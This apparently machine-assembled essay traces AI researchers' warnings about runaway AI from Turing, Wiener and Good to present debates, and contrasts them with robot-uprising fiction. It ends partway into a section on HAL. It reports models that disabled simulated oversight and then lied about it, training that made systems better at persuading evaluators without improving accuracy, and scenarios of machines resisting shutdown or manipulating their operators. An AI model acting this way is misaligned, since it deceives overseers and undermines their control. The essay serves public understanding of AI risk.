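# Computer scientists' public warnings about runaway AI, and how fiction has framed them

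## What AI researchers warn of, and how it differs from a robot uprising

Runaway AI is artificial intelligence whose abilities or actions grow beyond what people can direct or stop. Computer scientists have warned the public about it since 1951. By then audiences knew plenty of novels, plays and magazine stories in which artificial beings turn on their makers, and the warning and the stories have been hard to separate ever since. News outlets have often illustrated reports on ordinary AI research with stills from the *Terminator* films. Communication scholars call this framing, which means presenting a subject so that some features stand out and others are obscured. A picture of an armed metal skeleton emphasizes bodies and malice, which have little to do with what worries the researchers.

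Specialists usually speak of "loss of control." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. The worst of these scenarios are existential risks, meaning they could lead to human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its future. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people might also give up control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. The older and better-known argument is about a system released unintentionally.

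### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the idea that a capable machine pursues a goal, in the limited sense that describing a goal is the simplest way to explain what the machine does. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest way to explain the missile's path is that it has the goal of hitting its target. Engineers rarely write such goals into a modern AI system line by line. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure of success, and it develops whatever tendencies raise the score.

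An AI system can score well on the measure it was given without doing what its designers wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), describes an example from a 2017 experiment. Researchers wanted a simulated gardener to keep its tomatoes watered, and they rewarded it for having as few dry tomatoes in view as possible. The gardener learned to put a bucket over its head. Suppose the plot holds ten plants, each of which dries out some time after watering. A gardener that waters them has to keep walking from plant to plant, and at most moments one or two will be dry, so its score stays just below the maximum. With the bucket on, the gardener sees no dry tomatoes, so its score is immediately perfect and stays perfect while the plants die. This is a misspecified goal, one that leaves out something people care about, so that pursuing it well does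 harm. Making the gardener more intelligent would not solve the problem, because it would only find the bucket sooner.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined the same fault in a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Its owners ask it to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives tumours to everyone because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

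An AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers measure success correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned.

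Misalignment alone might be a nuisance that people could notice and repair. The case that it is dangerous rests on a further claim, that most goals are easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and commands more resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different ends converge on the same means. The gardener's score drops when someone lifts the bucket off, so a gardener that could foresee this would have a reason to keep people away from the bucket, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive and it has no feelings about people. Laboratories have seen roughly this kind of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers told some models to reach a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Because the instruction pushed them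 hard in that direction, the result is better evidence of what models can do than of what they are inclined to do.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Rapid growth might follow, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". Suppose the first system needs twelve months to build its successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The intervals are twelve months, six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and their total never passes two years. If people find a flaw in the third successor, they have at most six weeks to fix it before it passes to the fourth. This depends on the intervals halving. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the experiments need chips and power stations that can't be built any faster, the intervals may stay the same or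 lengthen, and people keep their chance to correct mistakes.

### Where the experts part ways

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has divided the argument into six claims about the years to 2070, all of which must be true for it to succeed. Thorstad examines this version. Powerful systems that act on goals will become possible and affordable; people will have strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

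Thorstad disputes the claim about power. Power would almost certainly help with many goals, but it is a stronger claim that many agents will therefore pursue it, and a much stronger one that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument depends on this last claim. Money would also help people with many goals, but it doesn't follow that they would rob a bank, because they care about other things too.

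Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to support the claim mathematically, by counting the ways an agent might value outcomes. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state it can reach only by staying on will make it stay on. Because shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to several, most such swaps favour staying on. Thorstad replies that the count has little bearing on how any real agent acquires its values. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her across, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training shapes what an agent values, and Turner's model leaves training out. That seems a fair criticism of the theorem, but the question then becomes how well training works, and the examples of the gardener and the coin are not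 reassuring about that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim has limited predictive value, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It is therefore most useful for superintelligence, the main subject of the warnings.

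Critics also doubt that systems that understand language will make the crude mistakes of simple agents. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already well behind the best, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the work. It refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. This is a fair point against the idea that a highly intelligent machine would misunderstand what people mean. But a sensible answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, and a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate.

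For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning about several of the disputed claims. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, which, if true, would defeat the argument at its first step. About half (51%) agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. These percentages are rough, because only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied. Respondents who saw AI as a tool also tended to believe that people can always turn AIs off and that the risks are overstated, and they knew less about AI safety research. Field takes this as a reason to explain AI safety better, but it may also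 be that people who see no danger have little reason to read about it.

The danger depends heavily on what people allow such systems to do. A misaligned chatbot that only answers customers has few ways to cause harm, while a system with access to cloud computing might copy itself elsewhere. Most leading developers now test new models for abilities that could undermine human control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but competition may push those who deploy the models to spend less on safeguards.

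### The robot-uprising story

In robot-uprising stories, artificial beings turn on their makers, usually out of resentment, hatred or fear. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the usual starting point, although its creature is not a machine and begins without malice. Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life, then runs away in fear. The creature teaches itself to speak, is rejected everywhere and asks Victor for a companion. Victor starts making one but destroys it, fearing that the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger humanity. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride and his closest friend. Film versions dropped most of this and encouraged audiences to see the creature as evil by nature.

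The English novelist Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) grew out of an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". Part of the novel is a treatise by a scholar in an imaginary country who applies the theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines. He is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, far faster than people can, though he fears no existing machine. He wants someone to check that movement "while we can still check it", even if that means destroying harmless machines, and he would not rely on any machine's moral sense. In response, his countrymen ban machinery. He speculates at length about whether machines might become conscious, but his case for acting early rests on the speed of change and doesn't require machines to hate people or revolt. This makes it closer to the modern warning than most later robot stories are.

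The robot uprising that people now have in mind took shape in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play by Karel Čapek about a factory that sells artificial workers to the whole world. The play introduced the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef coined from *robota*, Czech for drudgery or servitude. Its robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. In the English stage version of 1923, which the translator changed quite a bit from the original, a robot named Radius refuses to work and announces, "I want to be master over people." A manifesto soon orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. One of the scientists then confesses that he secretly made the robots more like human beings. He explains that they know they are superior and that "they hate us as they hate everything human".

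Čapek set the revolt within a second story that has aged rather better. Human births have stopped, and the universities petition for limits on robot production. The shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and manufacturers keep ordering them. Nobody demands a halt because, as the same scientist remarks, robots are convenient. Someone writing about competition between AI companies today would need to change little of this story.

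Isaac Asimov, who began reading science fiction in the 1930s, soon tired of robots that destroyed their creators. He later named the fear behind the plot the "Frankenstein complex" and thought it unreasoning. He reasoned that people would build safeguards into robots, just as they put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires. He wrote stories on that principle from 1939, and in 1942 he set out the safeguards as the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. His complaint about lazy plots was fair, but his remedy assumes away the problem of alignment. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, quotes the usual objection that a machine that obeyed the inaction clause strictly would have to interfere everywhere to prevent the slightest risk, while one that obeyed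 it loosely would need the human judgement that the rule leaves out. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm leave them with nothing they are allowed to do.

### Five points of difference

The difference researchers mention most is motive. Radius resents his masters and Frankenstein's creature wants revenge, but the misaligned system that researchers warn about would harm people without malice. The Future of Life Institute compares this to building a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill. The ants drown even though the builders don't hate them.

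Fiction often ties the danger of machines to consciousness. Čapek's robots grow dangerous as they grow more human, and in many later films the trouble starts when a machine becomes conscious. Researchers' warnings don't depend on consciousness. A driverless car that runs over a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capabilities relevant to loss of control, such as deception and the evasion of oversight. These all concern a system's outputs and their effects, with no assumption that the system experiences anything.

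A superintelligence could also be dangerous without a body. It would need only an internet connection, through which it could make money, develop weapons, and pay or trick people into doing physical work for it. The robots in Čapek's play, by contrast, have to physically surround the house before the last act.

The warnings and the fiction differ less clearly on speed. Čapek's revolt breaks out within days, but it follows years of warning signs, including wars fought with robot soldiers. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the warning period, so that a system goes from useful to uncontrollable before anyone understands the first signs. Researchers disagree about how likely that is.

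The greatest practical difference is whether people can fight back. A story needs a contest, so Čapek's besieged humans electrify the garden railing and kill a few attackers, having counted on bargaining with the secret formula for making robots. In the researchers' warning, an AI that far surpasses people at planning has no reason to reveal its intentions while it could still lose. Thorstad, setting out the case he criticises, notes that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly announce the plan. If that is right, fighting back would come too late, and people's chances depend on how they design, test and restrict these systems beforehand.

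### The case for the resemblance

Some people who take the warning seriously think that its advocates have overstated these differences. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the blogger skluug (2022) reduces the worry to two claims, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet, the military computer system that sets out to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The journalist Kelsey Piper had told a podcast audience in 2021 that AI risk looks little like *Terminator*, and had mocked stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". But skluug answers that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. It classes all people as a threat in the first film and attacks when its operators try to shut it down in the second, which is an example of instrumental convergence. skluug grants that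 the time travel is absurd and that the war is a "broadly fair fight", whereas a war against a superintelligence would not be, which makes the real worry "worse than Terminator". The film also fits only one version of the worry, in which a single system pulls ahead quickly. The researcher Paul Christiano has described others, in which people come to depend on many AI systems that then fail them.

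Yglesias made much the same case a month later in the newsletter Slow Boring, though he specified that he was comparing the danger from AI to Skynet, not to the android in the leather jacket. He reads Skynet as having been told to eliminate threats and concluding that everyone was one, which would make the film a story about a misspecified goal. The dialogue he quotes mentions no such instruction, so he added that part himself. Skynet's motive for striking does resemble the one researchers describe, which weakens the common reply that Hollywood's machines are merely spiteful. The resemblance does not extend to consciousness, since Skynet attacks after becoming "self-aware".

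Both writers think that denying the resemblance does harm. When an advocate says that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator* and then describes a machine that exterminates humanity, listeners are left wondering whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. skluug also suspects many advocates of dishonesty, of disowning the film because it sounds silly and not because it is wrong. Neither offers evidence of how audiences respond, and Yglesias is unsure whether reaching a mass audience matters much.

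## Turing and Wiener, 1951 to 1964: warnings told through fables

Newspapers were already frightening their readers with computers in the late 1940s. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites their predictions that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and that people would sink into "degenerate serfs", as well as a claim that a pilot model of one British computer was nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. In the earliest warnings by scientists, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener also used stories, but they chose a Victorian satire and old tales about magic.

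### Turing on the radio

Turing, the English mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, gave two BBC radio talks about thinking machines in 1951. One of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was a lecture for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester. Most of it is about how to build such a machine. Turing proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. It would record the situations it met, what it did in each and how that turned out, and it would consult this record whenever it had to choose. A schoolmaster would mark outcomes as good or bad with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing thought the machine would probably work out better rules for using its records at a late stage. Engineers now train AI systems in a broadly similar way, with a numerical score in place of the keys.

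Turing discusses the consequences of intelligent machines only in the last paragraph, where he asks his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines are possible. He expects intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thinks this fear is probably mistaken, since people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

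Turing's warning is very short. He doesn't explain why machines that think better than people would end up in charge of them, or what the machines would do then, so readers have to infer the explanation from his mention of *Erewhon*. Turing knew the book well. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reports that his mother thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine, and that he listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Butler's machines displace people without a revolt, by evolving faster than people do, so Turing presumably had something gradual in mind.

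The other talk, Turing's *Can digital computers think?*, went out on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Turing said that people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments. He compared the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day surpass us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. The danger from machines was much closer, he said, and if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

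Readers disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Oxford University Press presents him as a voice of sanity making fun of prophets of doom, and takes his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, as the sign that he was joking. But it does not quote him very carefully. It runs the two talks together, so that *Erewhon* seems to introduce the remark about pigs and rats, which Turing made in the other broadcast. It also reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". His sentence continues "but not astronomically remote", and he added that it was certainly something that "can give us anxiety".

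Gonçalves thinks that Turing was being ironic and serious at once. On this reading, Turing's targets were intellectuals who were sure of their own superiority, and he rather looked forward to machines humbling them. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, so it was probably not just a joke. If Gonçalves is right, Turing was an unusual alarmist, because he told the public to expect a loss of control but did not ask anyone to prevent it.

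A typical Third Programme broadcast had about 90,000 listeners, many of them academics and artists. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, found only one review of Turing's talk, by Martin Armstrong in the BBC's weekly *The Listener*. Armstrong disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it misused the word "think", not because it frightened him.

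The mathematician Douglas Hartree, another speaker in the series, had given listeners a reason not to worry. He told them that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and cited Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order, but replied that they may not know the consequences of their orders.

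### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with the belief that had reassured Hartree, that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Wiener wrote that people who held this belief had laughed off Butler's prediction that machines might take control. He thought they should give up the belief entirely.

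His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts in Britain) on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program rates each legal move on features such as command of the board, mobility and the number of pieces. It multiplies each rating by a fixed weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it can keep using that trick. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour the kinds of position that led to wins. In a later book Wiener gave 9, 4 and 4 as one possible set of weights for command, mobility and pieces, and 10, 3 and 2 as another. Suppose one move rates 2, 1 and 1 on these features and a second rates 1, 2 and 3. With the first set of weights the moves score 26 and 29, so the program plays the second move. With the other set they score 25 and 22, so it plays the first. The programmer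 wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not choose the new weights or the new move.

After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. A board game is weak support for that conclusion, since the programmer could still switch the computer off. In the later book Wiener also granted that this programmer was no expert and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. The example does support the smaller claim Turing had made against Lovelace, that someone can write a whole program and still not know what it will do.

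Wiener next warned that people might not be able to correct a machine in time. Even if they can eventually understand everything it does, they may need much longer to understand an action than the machine needs to carry it out. He gave the example of a driver who sees a wall too late and hits it, even with good brakes. He also compared the operators of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because their muscles, though sound, send back no information about the position of their limbs. People may likewise have a working switch but not know until too late that they should use it, and Turing's plan to turn off the power at strategic moments assumes that someone can recognize those moments.

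The most serious case Wiener considered was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that a learning machine would one day decide when to launch the missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. The machine would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and those games need rules for deciding who has won. If, for example, the rules awarded ten points for each enemy base destroyed and took away one for each of the country's own cities lost, a plan that destroyed forty bases and lost fifty cities would score 350. Keeping the peace would score nothing, so the machine would choose war. Wiener called such a result "a nominal victory on points" that sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

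This is a misspecified goal, described decades before AI researchers had a name for it. Wiener's general rule, which they still quote, was that people who use a machine they can't interfere with once it has started need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. The danger arises only when the machine has the wrong goal and acts too fast for people to stop and correct it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

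Wiener asked scientists to give up the "naive assumption" that using new powers faster is always better, and to imagine where using those powers fully would lead. He did not call for a ban on learning machines or for any particular safeguard.

### What the tales are for

Wiener used three tales to explain the danger to readers who had never seen a computer. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a lazy boy enchants a broom to carry water for him and then can't remember the spell that stops it. The broom does exactly what he told it to, and he has almost drowned by the time his master comes home. Wiener was most interested in the timing. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell, he might have drowned before he found it.

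In W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a dried paw from India grants three wishes to each of three owners. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from his son's factory reports that the machinery has killed the son and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering £200. The parents wish their son back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, the last wish is used to send it away. The father got exactly what he asked for, but he had not thought to add that his son should live. Instructions to a war machine are incomplete in the same way if they omit national survival.

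Wiener listed the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie among stories in which magic is literal-minded, but it fits less well because the genie takes no instruction literally. A fisherman opens a sealed jar and releases a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The genie had first meant to reward his rescuer, but changed his mind after ages of imprisonment. He is much closer to the resentful robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* than to the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The tale does show that it is easier to release a power than to contain it, although the fisherman eventually flatters the genie back into the jar.

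The broom and the paw are better illustrations than a revolt would be because the harm in them comes from obedience. A rebel has its own purposes and refuses orders, so the natural defence is to make machines more obedient. More obedience would not have helped the apprentice or the father, who needed a better order or a way to take the order back. The tales' weakness is that they are about magic, so a reader who thinks of computers as ordinary machinery may immediately reject the comparison.

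### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he argued, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

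Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and he was right that it had no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on its having one. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner without making a mistake. It makes as many bottles as possible, as he specified in advance, when he wanted to make money. Wiener was warning about the difference between the intention someone specifies and the intention they have, and Samuel treated the two as the same.

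The "subsidiary" intentions weaken Samuel's argument further. A program told to win at checkers may come to favour mobility because mobile pieces tend to win, which is harmless. But a machine with a larger task could, by following its programmer's rules, derive subsidiary aims that he would have forbidden if he had thought of them. This is how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. Samuel's account of where a machine's aims come from is compatible with it. His account rules out only a machine that forms aims from nothing, which Wiener had not predicted.

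Samuel had a better case on the practical question. The computers of 1960 filled rooms, ran programs that people had written by hand and controlled little that an operator couldn't shut down. A bad instruction is an ordinary bug if people can always find and repair it in time. Wiener would reply that they may not have enough time, but in 1960 this was a forecast, and he couldn't point to a machine that had outrun its operators outside a game.

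Samuel had not changed his mind when, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Wiener had said that the dangers of machines were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not of an independent will. Samuel approved of the paper and regretted the "almost paranoid obsession" with automation that came later, since the fears had proved largely unjustified. But Wiener's remark about stupidities is consistent with the bottle factory. Samuel himself also observed that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited, an expectation that the following decades had overturned.

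### "Revolt of the Machines"

Wiener's warning reached the general public through the press. In January 1960, shortly after the Chicago lecture and four months before the article in *Science*, *Time* magazine covered it under the title "Revolt of the Machines". The title reverses his argument. None of the dangerous machines in his examples revolts, and most of them are dangerous because they follow their instructions.

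The headlines did have some basis in the *Science* article, however, because one passage compares machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that no slave can be completely both. He added that as machines become more capable, the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer. Anyone who had seen *R.U.R.* could easily read this as a warning of rebellion. Wiener's own example was milder. In it, a clever Greek philosopher who belongs to a duller Roman ends up running his master's affairs. Wiener never quite reconciled this passage, which places the danger in the machine's intelligence, with the broom and the bottle factory, where the danger lies in the order the machine was given.

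By 1964 journalists were using Wiener's fable of the sorcerer's apprentice interchangeably with the story of Frankenstein's monster. Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with the old fear that man-made devices might overwhelm or destroy mankind, and gave the apprentice, the monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines as examples. The monster kills out of grievance, but the apprentice's broom has none, so a reader who treats the two as the same story will miss Wiener's point that a machine can do harm without one.

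### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener restated the warning at greater length in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book about questions that cybernetics shares with religion. The title refers to the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague brought to life in Jewish legend. Wiener called the machine the golem's modern counterpart, but he made more use of the monkey's paw story, and this time he stated its moral explicitly. He wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and that machines that learn will probably be just as literal. His main example was again the war game whose rules leave out survival.

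In the book, Wiener also considers why people would leave out something so important. No one has experienced a war in which both sides use atomic weapons, so the damage can only be guessed at, and officers and missile companies have reasons to prefer low estimates. When such people write the rules of the game, Wiener expects many of them to ask for the £200 and forget to mention the son. He also distrusts what he calls the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines because they never talk back and can take the blame for a terrible decision. He cites *R.U.R.* for its picture of the perfect subordinate, which makes no demands and never questions its master, and shows no interest in the robots' revolt.

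Wiener was more specific than before about safeguards. Engineers put great trust in "failsafe" devices, which ensure that a machine breaks down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself of water instead of exploding. He thought these useful against dangers that people already understand but of very little value against others, and he thought a remote danger that might exterminate the human race would be especially hard to recognise before it arrived. He put more faith in correction along the way, because people usually get what they want by checking their progress and adjusting, which they can't do with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He said he would hate to take the first ride in a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over.

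Wiener wanted experts to keep working alongside machines that translate or diagnose. He thought a medical machine could suggest things for a doctor to consider, but that letting it complete the diagnosis alone would sooner or later cause many deaths. For translation, he proposed a test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates the Danish back into English, and a reader compares the result with the original. Two machines that passed the English through unchanged would get a perfect mark. Wiener called the test necessary but not sufficient, and he wanted a human translator to stay on as the machine's teacher and critic.

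## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion and the computer in 2001: A Space Odyssey

Wiener warned about machines that would carry out a bad order too fast for anyone to stop them. I. J. Good was more interested in a machine that could design its own successor. Good, a British mathematician who had been Turing's chief statistician at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, set out the idea in two technical papers, in 1959 and 1965. Stanley Kubrick then consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and the film's computer, HAL 9000, became far more famous than the papers.

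### The argument

The first paper was a research report for IBM, which grew out of a lecture Good gave there in December 1958. It discusses how real nervous systems might learn, and then perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that learn by strengthening the connections between simple units. Near the end, Good imagined a machine "good enough" to design an even better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". This is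 the problem of alignment, and Good did not say how to solve it.

Good also doubted that an artificial brain would be much use until it came close to a "critical size", so people might pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He therefore favoured research on programming ordinary computers to behave intelligently, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the phrase "critical size" in lectures in 1949. He said that automata below this size could build only simpler automata, but above it each could build something more complex than itself, and the process could become explosive.

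Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine, which people now call a superintelligence, as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

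The first step of Good's argument is convincing. If people managed to build the machine, a better designer with the same materials should be able to improve on it. But "unquestionably" is too strong for the rest. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1, the second gains 1, the third gains a half, the fourth a quarter, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good said, yet none reaches 3. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good gave no reason to expect such gains.

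Good was more interested in persuading people that the machine was worth building. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This was a guess, but it explains why Bowden's joke was inadequate: it left out what the machine could do next.

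Someone had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", and doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. On those figures, the investment would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good had also admitted that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant, and he left this out of the calculation. If the machine is as likely to cost the world a megakeynes as to earn it one, its expected value is zero, which would not justify spending £100 million.

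### The missing proviso

In his best-known sentence, Good called the first machine of this kind "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the sentence often leave out this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, an online reference entry, ends the quotation at "make", which makes Good's claim appear unconditional.

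Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they could control it. A machine that was not docile could give bad advice, and people, being less intelligent, might not notice. In 1982 he wrote that one might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems involved in making a machine ethical, a plan with the same difficulty.

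Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. In the next paragraph, he discussed a story about a machine that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Wiener had been warning scientists about controlling machines for several years by then, but not about machines that design better machines.

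By 1970 Good had explained more fully why control would be difficult. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, as Turing had in 1951. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate it. It could suggest paying the operators well and choosing older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. In most of this scenario the machine relies on people taking its advice rather than on weapons. Good wrote that people should therefore watch the machine's "motivation", "just as we should with politicians". He hoped that experts would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose.

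### From survival to extinction

The 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good gave little argument for this. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and it might solve the social problems it created as well as those "created by microbes and men".

He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which nobody did. In 1959 he had been even bolder, guessing that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. He predicted the method much more accurately. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by reward and punishment, that would learn to handle ordinary language without anyone first solving the problems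 of meaning. This describes today's leading AI systems fairly well, except that he thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

Good later changed his mind about whether intelligent machines would help humanity survive. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Good's longtime assistant gave Barrat a copy after Good died. Writing in the third person, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that "he thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

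Barrat, who had previously counted Good among the optimists, calls this a U-turn. Good did change his mind about whether to hurry, but he had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. In 1970 he had even argued that a world of unconscious machines without people would be preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. His reason for despair in 1998 was new. He no longer thought finding a safe way to build the machine would be enough, because rival countries would build it anyway.

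### What Good and Minsky did for Kubrick

*2001* follows a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL, the talking computer that runs the ship, kills four of the five astronauts before the last one disconnects it.

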